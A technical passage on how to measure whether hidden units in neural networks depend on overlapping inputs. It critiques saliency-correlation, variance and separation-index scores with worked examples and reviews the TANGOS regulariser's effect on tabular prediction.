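This helps explain a puzzling result from Crabbé and van der Schaar. In networks trained on simple shapes, stronger pressure to disentangle was associated with higher correlation between saliency maps but lower entropy. They point to a latent unit that looked nearly inactive. Such a unit may depend on the same pixels as its neighbours, and so correlate with them, while adding almost nothing to the shares. That unit may well have been unimportant, but in an ordinary ReLU network small attributions don't show that a unit is unimportant,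 because the next layer can amplify its activation. One remedy is to multiply each unit's attributions by its influence on the output before taking shares, much as Neural Interaction Detection does with its factor zₖ.

Bertolini and colleagues instead compute a *variance score*. They rescale each unit's map to run from 0 to 1, take the variance across units at each location, and average over locations. They call a layer with a high score "concise" and expect conciseness to correlate with disentanglement.

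A high score doesn't require disjoint maps, though. If a fraction p of the units depends on a location (a value of 1) and the rest don't (a value of 0), the variance there is p(1 − p). It peaks at ¼ when exactly half the units share the location. Here is how it compares with the entropy in a layer of 100 units, if the units that depend on an input do so equally:

| Units that depend on the input | Entropy | Variance |
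|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 3.91 | 0.25 |
| 90 | 4.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0 |

In a layer of 100 units, an input that one unit uses has the same variance as an input that 99 units use. In the example network, with attributions made positive, two of the three units use x1 and one uses x3, yet both inputs score 2/9. A layer of 512 units would score 0.002 if only one unit used each location, and close to the maximum if locations were assigned to units by coin toss.

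Untrained copies of two image classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet18, scored near the maximum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a high score reflects something a network has learned. Bertolini and colleagues also found that a third classifier, AlexNet, scored far lower after training than before, and they took this as a sign of redundancy among its 9,216 units. They may be right, but the score would fall in the same way if training had reduced the number of units that depend on each location, which is the opposite of entanglement. For this comparison they had set every attribution to 0 or 1, so the formula p(1 − p) applies exactly.

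### Averages, inactive units and correlated inputs

Scoring a whole layer requires combining results across pairs of units and across examples, and how they are combined can matter as much as the formula. Jeffares and colleagues compute a cosine for each pair on each example and average the results, so every example counts equally. Crabbé and van der Schaar pool the pixels from all test images and compute one correlation per pair, so images with large attributions count for more.

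A signed score can miss shared input dependence under either procedure. Suppose one unit computes x1 and another computes the absolute value of x1. Their signed cosine is 1 when x1 is positive and −1 when x1 is negative. If the data contain equal numbers of positive and negative values, the signed cosine averages 0 and the absolute cosine averages 1, although the units depend on the same input on every example.

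Averaging over pairs can also hide whether units form groups. In the earlier example of a layer with 100 units and ten inputs, the units form ten groups of ten. Pairs within a group overlap completely and other pairs don't overlap at all, so the average score is 0.09. A layer in which every pair scored 0.09 would have the same average but no groups. The simplest way to tell the two layers apart is to draw the scores as a heat map, with a row and a column for each unit and similar units next to each other. The grouped layer then shows ten dark squares along the diagonal, while the other layer is an even pale grey.

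A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and a layer of 500 has 124,750. Jeffares and colleagues draw 50 pairs at random for each input, which is enough for a decent estimate of the average overlap. This works poorly for finding the few pairs that overlap most, because 50 draws cover only about 1% of the pairs in a layer of 100.

**Inactive units.** At (1, 3, 2, 0), B is off and its gradient is all zeros, so its cosine with any other unit is 0/0. Software often adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the score 0, as if B had no overlap with any other unit. Suppose all the units in a layer overlap completely when active, but each is off on a random half of the examples. Both units in a pair are then active a quarter of the time, so the average overlap is 0.25 if undefined scores are counted as 0, but 1 if they are left out.

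The lower number measures how much two units overlap on a typical example, and the higher one measures how much they overlap when both are active. Both are worth reporting, along with the share of pairs that were active together, because otherwise a layer can appear to become less entangled when its units have only become active less often.

**Correlated inputs.** Attributions treat inputs as separate even when they are identical throughout the data. If x3 always equals x1 and x4 always equals x2, A and C have the same value on every row but an overlap of zero. The weights are also partly arbitrary in such data, because ReLU(x1), ReLU(x3) and ReLU(½x1 + ½x3) give identical outputs. Two training runs can therefore produce networks that make the same predictions on every row but differ in overlap.

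Categorical features raise a similar problem. Jeffares and colleagues give each value of a category its own yes/no column, as is usual for tabular data. If one unit depends on the column for "married" and another on the column for "divorced", they count as separate under every pairwise score, although both depend on marital status. The same could happen in images if one unit used every other pixel of a patch and another unit used the remaining pixels.

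A reasonable fix is to group related inputs and add up the sizes of the attributions within each group before comparing units. With x1 and x3 in one group and x2 and x4 in the other, A and C both become (1, 1) and their cosine rises from 0 to 1. Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice is obvious for columns that encode one categorical variable but not for a hundred loosely correlated blood tests, so any report of the score should list the groups used.

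### A separation index

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) combine several of these ideas into one index in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*. They build a table with a row for each latent unit of a VAE and a column for each input feature, then reduce the table to one number between 0 and 1. They offer two ways to fill in the table.

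The *traversal* method moves one unit through a range of values while holding the others fixed, rebuilds the input each time, and records how much each rebuilt feature varies. For small movements, this variation is proportional to the square of the feature's derivative with respect to the unit. The method therefore measures which rebuilt features a unit affects, which can differ from the input features it depends on. For example, if x1 and x3 are duplicates, a unit might depend on x1 alone but still affect the rebuilt values of both.

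The *regression* method predicts each unit's value from the input features, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. It splits the coefficients into one table for associations that several units share and another for associations specific to each unit.

From either table, Lang and colleagues compute the index as

coverage × use × (total difference between rows) / (total size of rows).

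The difference between two rows is the sum, over features, of the gap between the sizes of their entries. Both totals run over all pairs of units. *Coverage* is the fraction of features with at least one strong entry, meaning one of the p largest in the table, where p is the number of features. *Use* is (K − 1)/(M − 1), capped at 1. K is an effective number of units, which is small when a few units have most of the strong entries, and M is the largest number of informative units found in any of several training runs. Without these two factors, a layer could score well by leaving out most features or by relying on one dominant unit.

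In the example network, units A and B have identical rows of absolute gradients, so their difference is 0 out of a possible 4. C differs from each of them by 4 out of 4. The ratio is therefore 8/12. Coverage is 1, and use is also 1 if all three units count as informative, so the index is 0.67.

The ratio is also flawed, because it counts a difference in strength as separation. Two units with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) depend on the same features in the same proportions, but their entries differ by a total of 2 out of a combined 6, so the ratio scores the pair as one-third separate.

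The choice of table matters more. On synthetic data with 15 features, a β-VAE (a common type of disentangled VAE) had an index of 0.366 with the traversal table, ranking last of six models, and 0.906 with the regression table, ranking fourth. The difference may be partly because the index uses only the unit-specific half of the regression. This excludes any overlap that the regression moves into the shared half, which would make units look more separate than they are.

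Lang and colleagues argue that the index agrees well with older disentanglement scores that require knowing the true generative factors, but the agreement is weaker on the 15-feature data. With the traversal table, the top two models on the index are also the top two on one older score, but the model that ranks third on the index ranks last on the other older score. Low values also need careful interpretation. On gene-expression data, all six models scored below 0.1 with the traversal table, and Lang and colleagues suggest that this reflects the biology, since one gene often takes part in several processes.

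Training the same network again gives the units a different order, so unit 1 in one run may correspond to unit 3 in the next. Their procedure therefore matches units whose rows correlate before averaging tables across runs. The mean cosine needs no matching, because an average over all pairs doesn't depend on the order.

### Collisions between features

Overlap concerns how many units share an input, but another group of measures counts how many features share a unit. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that evaluate logical formulas. Each formula is made of groups of inputs, called clauses, and is true if all the inputs in at least one clause are on. Each clause is a feature. Two features *collide* at a unit when the unit's support contains all the inputs of both.

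In the example network, let {x1, x2} be one feature and {x3, x4} another. A and B overlap completely, but there are no collisions because no unit depends on all four inputs. Adding a unit ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4) would create one collision. If each input in the original network is instead a separate feature, x1 and x2 collide at both A and B, and x3 and x4 collide at C. The count depends on the list of features, which is available for a logical formula but usually not for a trained network.

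The definition makes collisions easy to calculate. Suppose each feature has k inputs, and α new units replace every original unit, each keeping a random 1/α of its inputs. Each new unit has a probability of about α^(−2k) of containing all 2k inputs of two given features. There are α times as many units, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of α^(2k − 1). For clauses of four inputs and α = 2, it falls by a factor of 128, with no increase in the number of incoming weights. Kong and colleagues also reported collision rates at the level of edges, the individual non-zero weights, and found them lower in networks whose units they had split along clause boundaries.

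They use two further measures, and both show how far this question is from overlap. One is the average cosine between units' weight vectors, which they treat as a sign of polysemanticity and which has the cancellation problem of any signed cosine. The other is feature *capacity*, from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*. If wᵢ is the list of weights from feature i to every unit, its capacity is

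Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)².

For the example network, with each input as a feature, x1 has the weights (1, 1, 0) and x2 has (1, −1, 0). These are orthogonal, so each input has a capacity of 1, the maximum. The weights of x3 and x4 are both (0, 0, 1), so each has a capacity of ½. By this measure, the two inputs that A and B share are perfectly represented, and the two inputs to C, which overlaps with no other unit, are crowded. Both results are correct, because A and B together determine x1 and x2, at least while both units are active, but C gives only the sum of x3 and x4.

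### How many units one must read together

None of the scores so far distinguishes two units that repeat each other from two that are informative only in combination. *Partial Information Decomposition Reveals the Structure of Neural Representations* (Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) uses information theory to do this. The paper divides the information that a layer carries about the correct label into pieces, according to which units or combinations of units provide it, and finds the smallest number of units needed to obtain each piece. The layer's *representational complexity* is the average of these numbers, weighted by the amount of information in each piece.

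If four labels each have their own on/off unit, the complexity is 1. If four on/off units encode 16 labels in binary, the complexity is 1.67. Identifying the label takes all four units, but the complexity is below 4 because one unit alone shows whether the label is odd or even. If the label depends on whether exactly one of two units is above a threshold, either unit is useless on its own and the complexity is 1.89, close to the maximum of 2.

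Suppose x1 and x2 are independent coin flips, 0 or 1, and the label is x1. A is x1 + x2, which determines the label only when it is 0 or 2, so A carries 0.5 bits about the label. B is 1 only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0, and carries 0.31 bits. Together they determine the label completely, so they carry 1 bit. Since 0.5 and 0.31 add up to only 0.81, at least 0.19 bits are available only from reading both units. Two copies of ReLU(x1) have the same absolute cosine as A and B, which is 1, but each copy carries 1 bit and the two together still carry only 1 bit.

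Representational complexity describes information about the label but not which inputs that information came from, so it can't replace an overlap score. Four units with four separate inputs can have a complexity of 1, and so can two copies of one unit. The measure also requires activations that take a limited number of values. In an ordinary network with continuous activations, the information in a layer is usually either infinite or the same for every layer, so Ehrlich and colleagues trained networks whose units had only a few possible levels. The calculation also grows very quickly, from 7,579 possible pieces of information for five units to more than 7.8 million for six, so for larger layers they sample units or treat groups of units as one.

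## What overlap looks like in ordinarily trained networks

A score measures how much the units of a layer overlap, but a picture is needed to see which inputs they share. Most of the evidence about ordinary networks, meaning those trained with no penalty on overlap, comes from a handful of such pictures and a few measurements. They show a lot of overlap, and two common methods of preventing overfitting seem to increase it. But in some ordinary networks, many units specialise on their own.

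### Four ways to draw overlap

The most direct way to see overlap is in a grid of saliency maps for one image, with one map per unit. If the same region is bright in every map, all the units depend on it. Jeffares and colleagues drew such a grid for ten units in their digit classifier, and other test images gave consistent results. A grid of ten maps is easy to read, but comparing 500 by eye is impractical.

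For tabular data, a heatmap with a row for each unit and a column for each input does the same job. Lang and colleagues draw one for the latent units of their VAEs. Reading along a row shows how specialised a unit is, and reading down a column shows how many units share an input. A similarity matrix is the unit-by-unit heat map of overlap scores described earlier. Here are both for the example network at (3, 1, 2, 0), with the sizes of the gradients on the left and the absolute cosines on the right:

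| Unit | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right half shows that A and B share inputs, but only the left half shows that those inputs are x1 and x2. The similarity matrix is more practical for large inputs. For 100 units and a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph, it has 10,000 cells, while the unit-by-input heatmap has 15 million.

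Another option is to combine all the units into one summary map. Bertolini and colleagues compare three ways of doing this: at each input, take the mean of the units' attributions, the mean of their absolute values, or their variance. In the example network, these give:

| Input | Gradients of A, B and C | Mean | Absolute mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
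| x2 | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| x3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| x4 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Like the earlier summed map, the mean map shows nothing for x2. The absolute mean map correctly gives x1 and x2 the same value, since two units depend on each. The variance map again doesn't distinguish x1 from x3, and it makes x2 three times as bright as either only because A and B have opposite signs.

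Bertolini and colleagues recommend the variance for finding the features that dominate a layer, because it gives a sparser map. For values between 0 and 1 with mean m, the variance can't exceed m(1 − m), so it is never above the mean. They recommend the absolute mean for finding parts of an image that the layer fails to capture. Both uses are sensible, but no summary map shows overlap. A pixel could have an absolute mean of 0.1 because one unit in ten depends on it strongly or because all ten depend on it weakly.

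### Why the maps need a common scale

Suppose the example network had a fourth unit, D = ReLU(0.01x1 + 0.01x2). Plotting software often rescales each map so that its largest value is white. D's attributions of 0.01 would then look as bright as A's attributions of 1, and the two maps would be identical. If an inactive unit's attributions are only rounding errors scattered over the image, the same rescaling turns them into a full-contrast map, and the unit seems to depend on every input.

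Jeffares and colleagues avoid this by rescaling all ten maps together, so that the lowest attribution across the maps becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the attributions are signed and run from −1 to 3, for example, an attribution of zero becomes 0.25. The unit then doesn't depend on pixels shown in dark grey, but depends strongly and negatively on pixels shown in black. Plotting absolute values is less confusing.

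But a common scale would make D's map almost blank, even though D depends on exactly the same inputs as A. A unit with small attributions can still be important, so it helps to print each map's largest value beside it.

### Separate factors can share the same pixels

If each latent unit of a disentangled VAE tracks one generative factor, the unit's saliency map should show which factor it tracks. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on 240 networks.

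For each image, a VAE's encoder gives every latent unit a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The decoder rebuilds the image from a random draw, μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β × KL,

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the units' distributions are from a standard normal one. For one unit it is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every image, in which case the unit is pure noise. KL is in effect a charge for carrying information. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and a *β-VAE* usually has a higher β, which tends to push the units towards separate factors.

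A *TC-VAE* splits the KL term into three parts and multiplies only one of them, the total correlation, by β. The total correlation is zero when the latent units are statistically independent across the dataset.

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 20 models of each type at β = 1, 5 and 10 on each of two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and dSprites (simple computer-generated shapes with known factors such as position and scale). They computed the maps with Gradient SHAP, averaged the Pearson correlation over all pairs of units, and computed the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between β and that average. In an appendix they did the same for the entropy, which is higher when more units share a pixel.

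| Dataset | Latent units | β and map correlation | β and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3 | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| dSprites | 6 | +0.43 | −0.76 |

On MNIST, stronger disentanglement went with slightly less overlap. This is weak evidence of an effect, because with 120 models, chance would produce a rank correlation at least that far from zero about one time in ten. On dSprites, the maps became more similar as β rose, by much more than chance would explain. The dSprites model with the lowest map correlation was a TC-VAE with β = 1. That value leaves the total correlation term unchanged, so the model was in effect an ordinary VAE with no extra pressure to disentangle.

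Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the rise on dSprites to the shapes' edges, which show both position and size. To see the effect in numbers, take a bar of five white pixels in a black row. One unit measures the bar's size by adding up the pixels, and another measures its position by averaging the locations of the white ones. On the five white pixels, gradient times input gives:

- size: (1, 1, 1, 1, 1)
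- position: (−0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0.4)

Each unit tracks one factor perfectly, yet their absolute cosine is 0.85. Their Pearson correlation is 0, so the study's measure would not detect this overlap. This is a reason to treat the table's exact figures with caution, but not to expect less overlap than they suggest.

The individual maps were hard to read in other ways too. One dSprites unit depended on the interior of a square in one image and only on the edges of a similar square in another. An MNIST unit seemed sensitive to one image and insensitive to a similar one. (Each image has its own brightness scale, so the unit may simply have been fainter than its neighbours the second time.)

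The entropy may have fallen only because some units became nearly inactive. A higher β penalizes information more heavily, so a unit that adds little to the reconstruction may come to carry mostly noise. Lang and colleagues call such a unit collapsed and identify it by an average KL close to zero, which is a better test than a dark map. Even at its lowest, the entropy stayed fairly close to its maximum, so several units still depended on a typical pixel.

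One weakness of the study is that it uses β as a proxy for disentanglement. A high β doesn't guarantee that each unit tracks one factor, so units in some of these models may have responded to several factors as well as sharing pixels.

### Weight decay and dropout

For networks that predict a label or a number, the main measurements come from Jeffares and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks to predict the next day's peak temperature from South Korean weather-station data, using 1,000 rows and 45 input columns from the public UCI dataset repository. They trained some of the networks with one of two standard methods for reducing overfitting. *L2 weight decay* adds the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, which keeps weights small. *Dropout* sets randomly chosen units to zero at each training step. Both methods made the attributions of different units more similar.

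Dropout fairly clearly encourages overlap, because it makes training favour copies of the same information in several units, and those copies share inputs. If dropout removes each unit half the time, information carried by a single unit is missing on half of the training steps. With two copies it is missing on a quarter of them, and with four copies on a sixteenth.

Jeffares and colleagues suggest that, with L2 regularization, the units collapse onto the same weighted subset of inputs as the weights shrink. This probably happens because weight decay erases each unit's initial random weights and leaves only those that fitting the data keeps restoring. Suppose two units have the weights (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 2), where the 1s are useful and the 2s are left over from the start of training. Their absolute cosine is 0.33, and it rises to 0.98 once the leftover weights shrink to 0.2.

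Weight decay also spreads weights over correlated inputs. If x1 and x3 are identical, the weights (1, 0) and (½, ½) on them give the same output, but their squares sum to 1 and ½ respectively, so weight decay favours the second. A unit that used only x1 and a unit that used only x3 would therefore both drift towards using the two inputs together. This is relevant to weather records, which have many columns that nearly repeat each other.

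The L2 networks also matched TANGOS on the paper's measure of sparsity. But that measure is the total size of a unit's attributions, which falls whenever the weights shrink, so a low value doesn't mean the unit depends on few inputs.

This effect comes from one small dataset and may not be general. But the network behind the grid of ten digit units was trained with L2 weight decay, so the decay may have caused some of the overlap the grid shows.

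### Three image classifiers

Bertolini and colleagues computed variance scores for three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception V3 and ResNet18 scored close to the maximum of 0.25 both before and after training. AlexNet averaged about 75% of the maximum before training and much less afterwards.

A score near the maximum means that each location is "on" for about half of the units (about 256 of the 512 in ResNet18). It doesn't mean that units depend on separate parts of the image. Untrained AlexNet's score of about 0.19 is equally consistent with each location being "on" for a quarter of the units or for three quarters of them.

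Even the figure of one half may come from the scaling. Bertolini and colleagues rescaled each unit's map separately to run from 0 to 1 and counted a location as on if its value was above 0.5. The maps had positive and negative values, so if the two were about equally strong, zero landed near 0.5 and "on" meant little more than "positive". In a network with random weights, about half of the attributions are positive, which would explain why untrained networks score so well. Scaling each map separately also gives units with tiny attributions the same weight as units with large ones. The scores are therefore decent evidence that training changed AlexNet's maps considerably, but they don't show how many units depend on any given part of a photograph.

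### Where the overlap comes from

Overlap has several causes, and a different training method could remove only some of them.

In a fully connected layer, every unit has a weight on every input, and almost all of these weights start out nonzero. The units therefore overlap before training begins, and training has to remove that overlap. The average absolute cosine of the starting weights is at the chance level, about 0.64 for normally distributed weights and 0.75 for uniform ones. In a convolutional layer, each unit depends on a small patch of the input, so units that are far apart start with no overlap, while channels at the same position share the whole patch.

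**Correlated inputs.** When two input columns are identical, every training step changes a unit's weights on them by the same amount. A unit that learns to use one therefore learns to use the other, even without weight decay.

A layer with more units than its task needs can end up with redundant units that are near copies of each other. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) trained a "student" network with ten hidden units to imitate a "teacher" network with two. The student's units were almost nothing like the teacher's at first, but by the end each had a cosine of about 0.999 with one of the teacher's two units. Because there were only two units to match, at least nine of the student's ten must be a near copy of another student unit.

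**Tasks that need an input twice.** Suppose a network with one hidden layer should output 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. If no unit depended on both inputs, the output would be a function of x1 plus a function of x2. Its values at (0, 0) and (1, 1) would then have the same total as its values at (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the task requires totals of 0 and 2. At least one unit must therefore depend on both inputs. A single ReLU unit can't do the whole job, so there must be another unit that depends on x1 or x2, and the two overlap. ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) are enough. (Their overlap appears only in a pooled score.)

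### Units that specialise on their own

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., August 2026) describes networks in which many units specialise without any penalty or explicit requirement that they do so. The units specialise when different inputs matter in different parts of the data.

The clearest experiment uses 60 inputs and 25 clusters of examples. In cluster 7, for instance, input 7 is close to 1, the rest of the first 25 inputs are close to 0, and the correct output depends only on input 32. The last ten inputs don't affect the correct output in any cluster. The network has one layer of 4,096 hidden units and trains on 500,000 examples without cluster labels.

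A unit counts as specialised if at least 81% of its squared weight falls on the two inputs that matter for one cluster. A specialised unit counts as monosemantic if more than half of its total squared activation comes from that cluster. The percentages below leave out units with a negligible influence on the output. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. ReGLU and SwiGLU units compute two weighted sums, apply a nonlinear function to one so that it acts as a gate, and multiply the results.

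| Type of unit | Active units | Specialised (% of active) | Monosemantic (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 96 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 72 |

Almost no unit with randomly oriented weights would pass the test for specialisation, so the specialisation comes from training. Still, five out of six active ReLU units don't pass. The ReLU network has about 610 specialised units, or 24 per cluster if they are evenly spread. Units for the same cluster share both of their main inputs, but there is almost no overlap between units for different clusters.

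Specialised units can fail to be monosemantic because input 32 varies as much in the other 24 clusters as in cluster 7. A unit with nearly all its weight on input 32 passes the test for specialisation but is active in every cluster. To stay off outside cluster 7, it also needs enough weight on input 7 and a suitable constant.

Another experiment shows that a unit can be monosemantic, responding to one kind of example, and still share most of its inputs with other units. The task has 40 inputs and 50 clusters, and in each cluster the output depends on a random weighted sum of the same 20 inputs. Of the active ReLU units, 22% aligned with a single cluster's directions, and 99.5% of those were monosemantic. These directions spread over many inputs, so units for different clusters must overlap heavily.

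Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that units specialise in a simplified case where the weights start out very small. The network's output is then close to zero, so the units barely affect one another's training, and each moves towards a direction that predicts the output well by itself. For this kind of data, the only stable directions belong to single clusters, so a unit that mixes clusters drifts towards one of them. Its random starting weights determine which one, so a layer needs more units than clusters to make it likely that every cluster is covered. By their formula, 196 units give at least a 99% chance of covering 25 clusters. The proof concerns the direction of the weights early in training and doesn't extend to monosemanticity.

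Mele and colleagues studied a network that develops both specialised and widely spread units. It has 50 inputs arranged in a ring and 30 hidden units, and it learns to distinguish patterns that change slowly around the ring from patterns that change quickly. After training, 15 units had their weights concentrated on a limited set of inputs, and the other 15 had wave-like weights that extended much further. Either group alone could separate the two kinds of pattern, so the task didn't force the units to specialise. Training included L2 weight decay, so weight decay doesn't always push every unit onto the same inputs.

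## Training units to read different inputs

Ordinary training leaves a lot of overlap, and on the weather data weight decay and dropout added to it. In 2023, Jeffares and colleagues introduced TANGOS to push the other way. It adds two penalties to the loss that training minimises:

prediction error + λ₁ × specialisation + λ₂ × orthogonalisation.

The *specialisation term* is the sum of the absolute values of a unit's attributions on one example, averaged over units and examples. The *orthogonalisation term* is the cosine between two units' attribution vectors, averaged over pairs and examples. The formula doesn't specify whether this is the absolute cosine or the size of the signed one. In the example network at (3, 1, 2, 0), each unit's absolute attributions sum to 2, so the specialisation term is 2. A and B have an absolute cosine of 1 and the other two pairs have 0, so the orthogonalisation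 term is 1/3.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the penalty counts relative to prediction error during training. Jeffares and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 100 for λ₁ and 0.1 and 1 for λ₂, and kept the combination that predicted best on held-out data.

The effect is easiest to see in the first layer. When a ReLU unit is on, its gradient with respect to the input is its row of weights, so the specialisation term is the sum of the weights' absolute values. This term pulls every non-zero weight towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. Weights that contribute little to prediction end up at or near zero, and the rest settle where the pull balances their benefit to prediction. If two units both depend on x1, the orthogonalisation term rewards making one of them depend relatively less on x1.

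Training requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, and this loss already contains derivatives, so the software has to differentiate twice. It can do this, but it has to hold the layer's Jacobian in memory. For 100 units and the 45 columns of the weather data, the Jacobian has 4,500 entries per example. For a colour photograph it can have millions, which is one reason to start with tabular data.

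TANGOS samples only 50 pairs of units per example because comparing every pair would take more computation. For a layer of 100 units, one pass through 1,000 examples still gives 50,000 samples, or about ten per pair on average. In tests on one dataset, running time grew in proportion to the number of sampled pairs, and sampling more pairs improved predictions only slightly.

### Why it might improve prediction

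A network that predicts a number usually ends with a weighted sum of the units in its last hidden layer. Jeffares and colleagues treat this sum as an ensemble, in which every unit makes its own rough prediction. If the weights αₖ add up to 1, an identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in 1994 applies:

(f − y)² = Σ αₖ(hₖ − y)² − Σ αₖ(hₖ − f)².

Here y is the correct answer, hₖ is the value of unit k and f is the average of the hₖ weighted by αₖ. The error of the ensemble equals the average error of its members minus their *diversity*, which is how widely they spread around the joint prediction f. The proof writes hₖ − y as (hₖ − f) + (f − y), squares it and takes the weighted average over the units. The cross terms add up to 2(f − y) × Σ αₖ(hₖ − f), which is zero because f is the weighted average of the hₖ.

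Suppose the correct answer is 10 and two equally weighted units have the values 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, an average of 10. The joint prediction is 11, and each unit is 3 away from it, so the diversity is 9 and the ensemble's error is 10 − 9 = 1. Two units that both have the value 13 have a lower average squared error, 9, but their diversity is zero, so the ensemble's error is also 9.

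Jeffares and colleagues tested this explanation on the weather data, using a network whose output weights had to add up to 1. Several regularisation methods lowered the overall error, but only TANGOS did so by raising diversity. The others lowered the average error of the units.

This is decent evidence about how TANGOS networks differ from others, but units that read different inputs don't necessarily have diverse values. If x3 always equals x1 and x4 always equals x2, A and C have no diversity despite sharing no inputs, and A and B have plenty despite sharing all of theirs. More diversity also doesn't necessarily reduce the ensemble's error. If the two units above had the values 5 and 17, their diversity would rise from 9 to 36 and their average error from 10 to 37, so the ensemble's error would still be 1. And in an ordinary network the output weights don't have to add up to 1, so a unit's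 value may not resemble a prediction.

### How well it predicted

The main comparison used 20 tabular datasets from the UCI repository, ten for regression (predicting a number) and ten for classification (predicting a category). Jeffares and colleagues kept only the first 1,000 rows of the larger datasets, and the smallest had 270. The baselines were an unregularised network and six common methods: L1 and L2 weight penalties, dropout, batch normalisation, input noise and mixup, which trains on blends of two examples.

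TANGOS had the lowest test error on 10 of the 20 datasets and the second lowest on six. Its average rank among the eight methods was 1.9 for regression and 1.7 for classification. L2 came next, with average ranks of 3.4 and 2.7. One-sided tests of TANGOS against L2, paired by dataset, gave p-values of 0.006 and 0.026.

Many of the margins were small. On the Boston housing data, TANGOS had a mean squared error of 0.166 and L2 had 0.183, but results for each varied by about 0.03 between training runs. TANGOS also had a slight advantage because its best result was picked from six combinations of settings, while L1, L2 and dropout had three settings each. However, TANGOS also beat L2 on a large dataset, Dionis, which has 416,188 rows, whether the network trained on a tenth, half or all of the training rows.

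Combining TANGOS with each of the six rival methods lowered the average error, though not the error on every dataset. With batch normalisation, the error on Boston housing rose from 0.190 to 0.220. The gains were smaller on the FT-Transformer, then a leading network design for tabular data. After tuning, TANGOS raised its accuracy from 72.0% to 72.7% on one dataset and from 72.7% to 72.9% on another. This matched the accuracy of CatBoost, a method based on decision trees that was still the simpler choice.

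Jeffares and colleagues also trained networks with each penalty alone. The table gives test error, so lower is better. The top three datasets are for classification and the bottom three are for regression.

| Dataset | No penalty | Specialisation only | Orthogonalisation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.072 | 0.070 |
| Credit | 0.463 | 0.447 | 0.370 | 0.363 |
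| Hepatitis C | 0.332 | 0.384 | 0.207 | 0.219 |
| Bioconcentration | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.269 | 0.247 |
| Boston housing | 0.198 | 0.184 | 0.192 | 0.183 |
| Wine quality | 0.673 | 0.671 | 0.653 | 0.638 |

The orthogonalisation penalty alone gave more than half of the gain from using both penalties on the credit, hepatitis C, bioconcentration and wine quality datasets. The specialisation penalty alone did worse than no penalty on two datasets. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that specialisation without orthogonalisation can make several units rely on the same few inputs, though there may also be a simpler explanation.

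### Shrinking without specialising

Like the entropy measure, the specialisation term depends on the scale of the weights. Dividing all of A's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. A still depends equally on x1 and x2, but its absolute attributions now add up to 0.2 instead of 2. Doing the same to B and C cuts the layer's specialisation term from 2 to 0.2. Larger divisors can bring the term arbitrarily close to zero without making any unit more specialised.

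Three things limit this in practice: outgoing weights take time to grow, training stops after at most 200 passes through the data, and weight decay, if present, penalises large outgoing weights. The constant pull towards zero also removes some useless weights during training.

A better measure of specialisation is the ratio of the sum of a unit's absolute attributions to the Euclidean length of its attribution vector. This ratio is 1 for a unit that depends on one input and √k for a unit that depends equally on k inputs. For A it is √2 whatever the divisor. The orthogonalisation term is a cosine, so it is also unaffected by scale, which may be why it accounted for most of the effect on four of the six datasets.

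### Running out of directions

In d dimensions, at most d non-zero vectors can be mutually orthogonal. Three of the 20 datasets, on proteins, abalone and breast cancer, have only nine columns. If all 100 units in a layer are on for some example, at most nine can have mutually orthogonal attributions. By the formula given earlier for the absolute cosine, the average over all pairs is then at least 0.10, and the same lower limit applies to the size of the signed cosine. Requiring disjoint supports uses up the inputs faster, since nine columns allow only three units that depend on three columns each.

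Inactive units don't count toward the penalties, because their attributions are all zero. A layer with hundreds of units could therefore have no overlap on any example if only a few were active at a time. But the penalties don't directly push training toward fewer active units. A small change in a ReLU unit's constant doesn't alter any of the slopes, so the derivative of both penalties with respect to it is zero.

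### Disjoint inputs and interactions

Suppose TANGOS worked perfectly and every unit in the last hidden layer had its own group of inputs. The output would be a function of the first group plus a function of the second group, and so on. Such a model can't represent an interaction between groups, such as x1 × x3. As before, a sum of separate functions must have the same total at (0, 0) and (1, 1) as at (0, 1) and (1, 0), but for the product the totals are 1 and 0. (In a classifier, the sum usually sets the log-odds, so those would be additive rather than the probabilities.)

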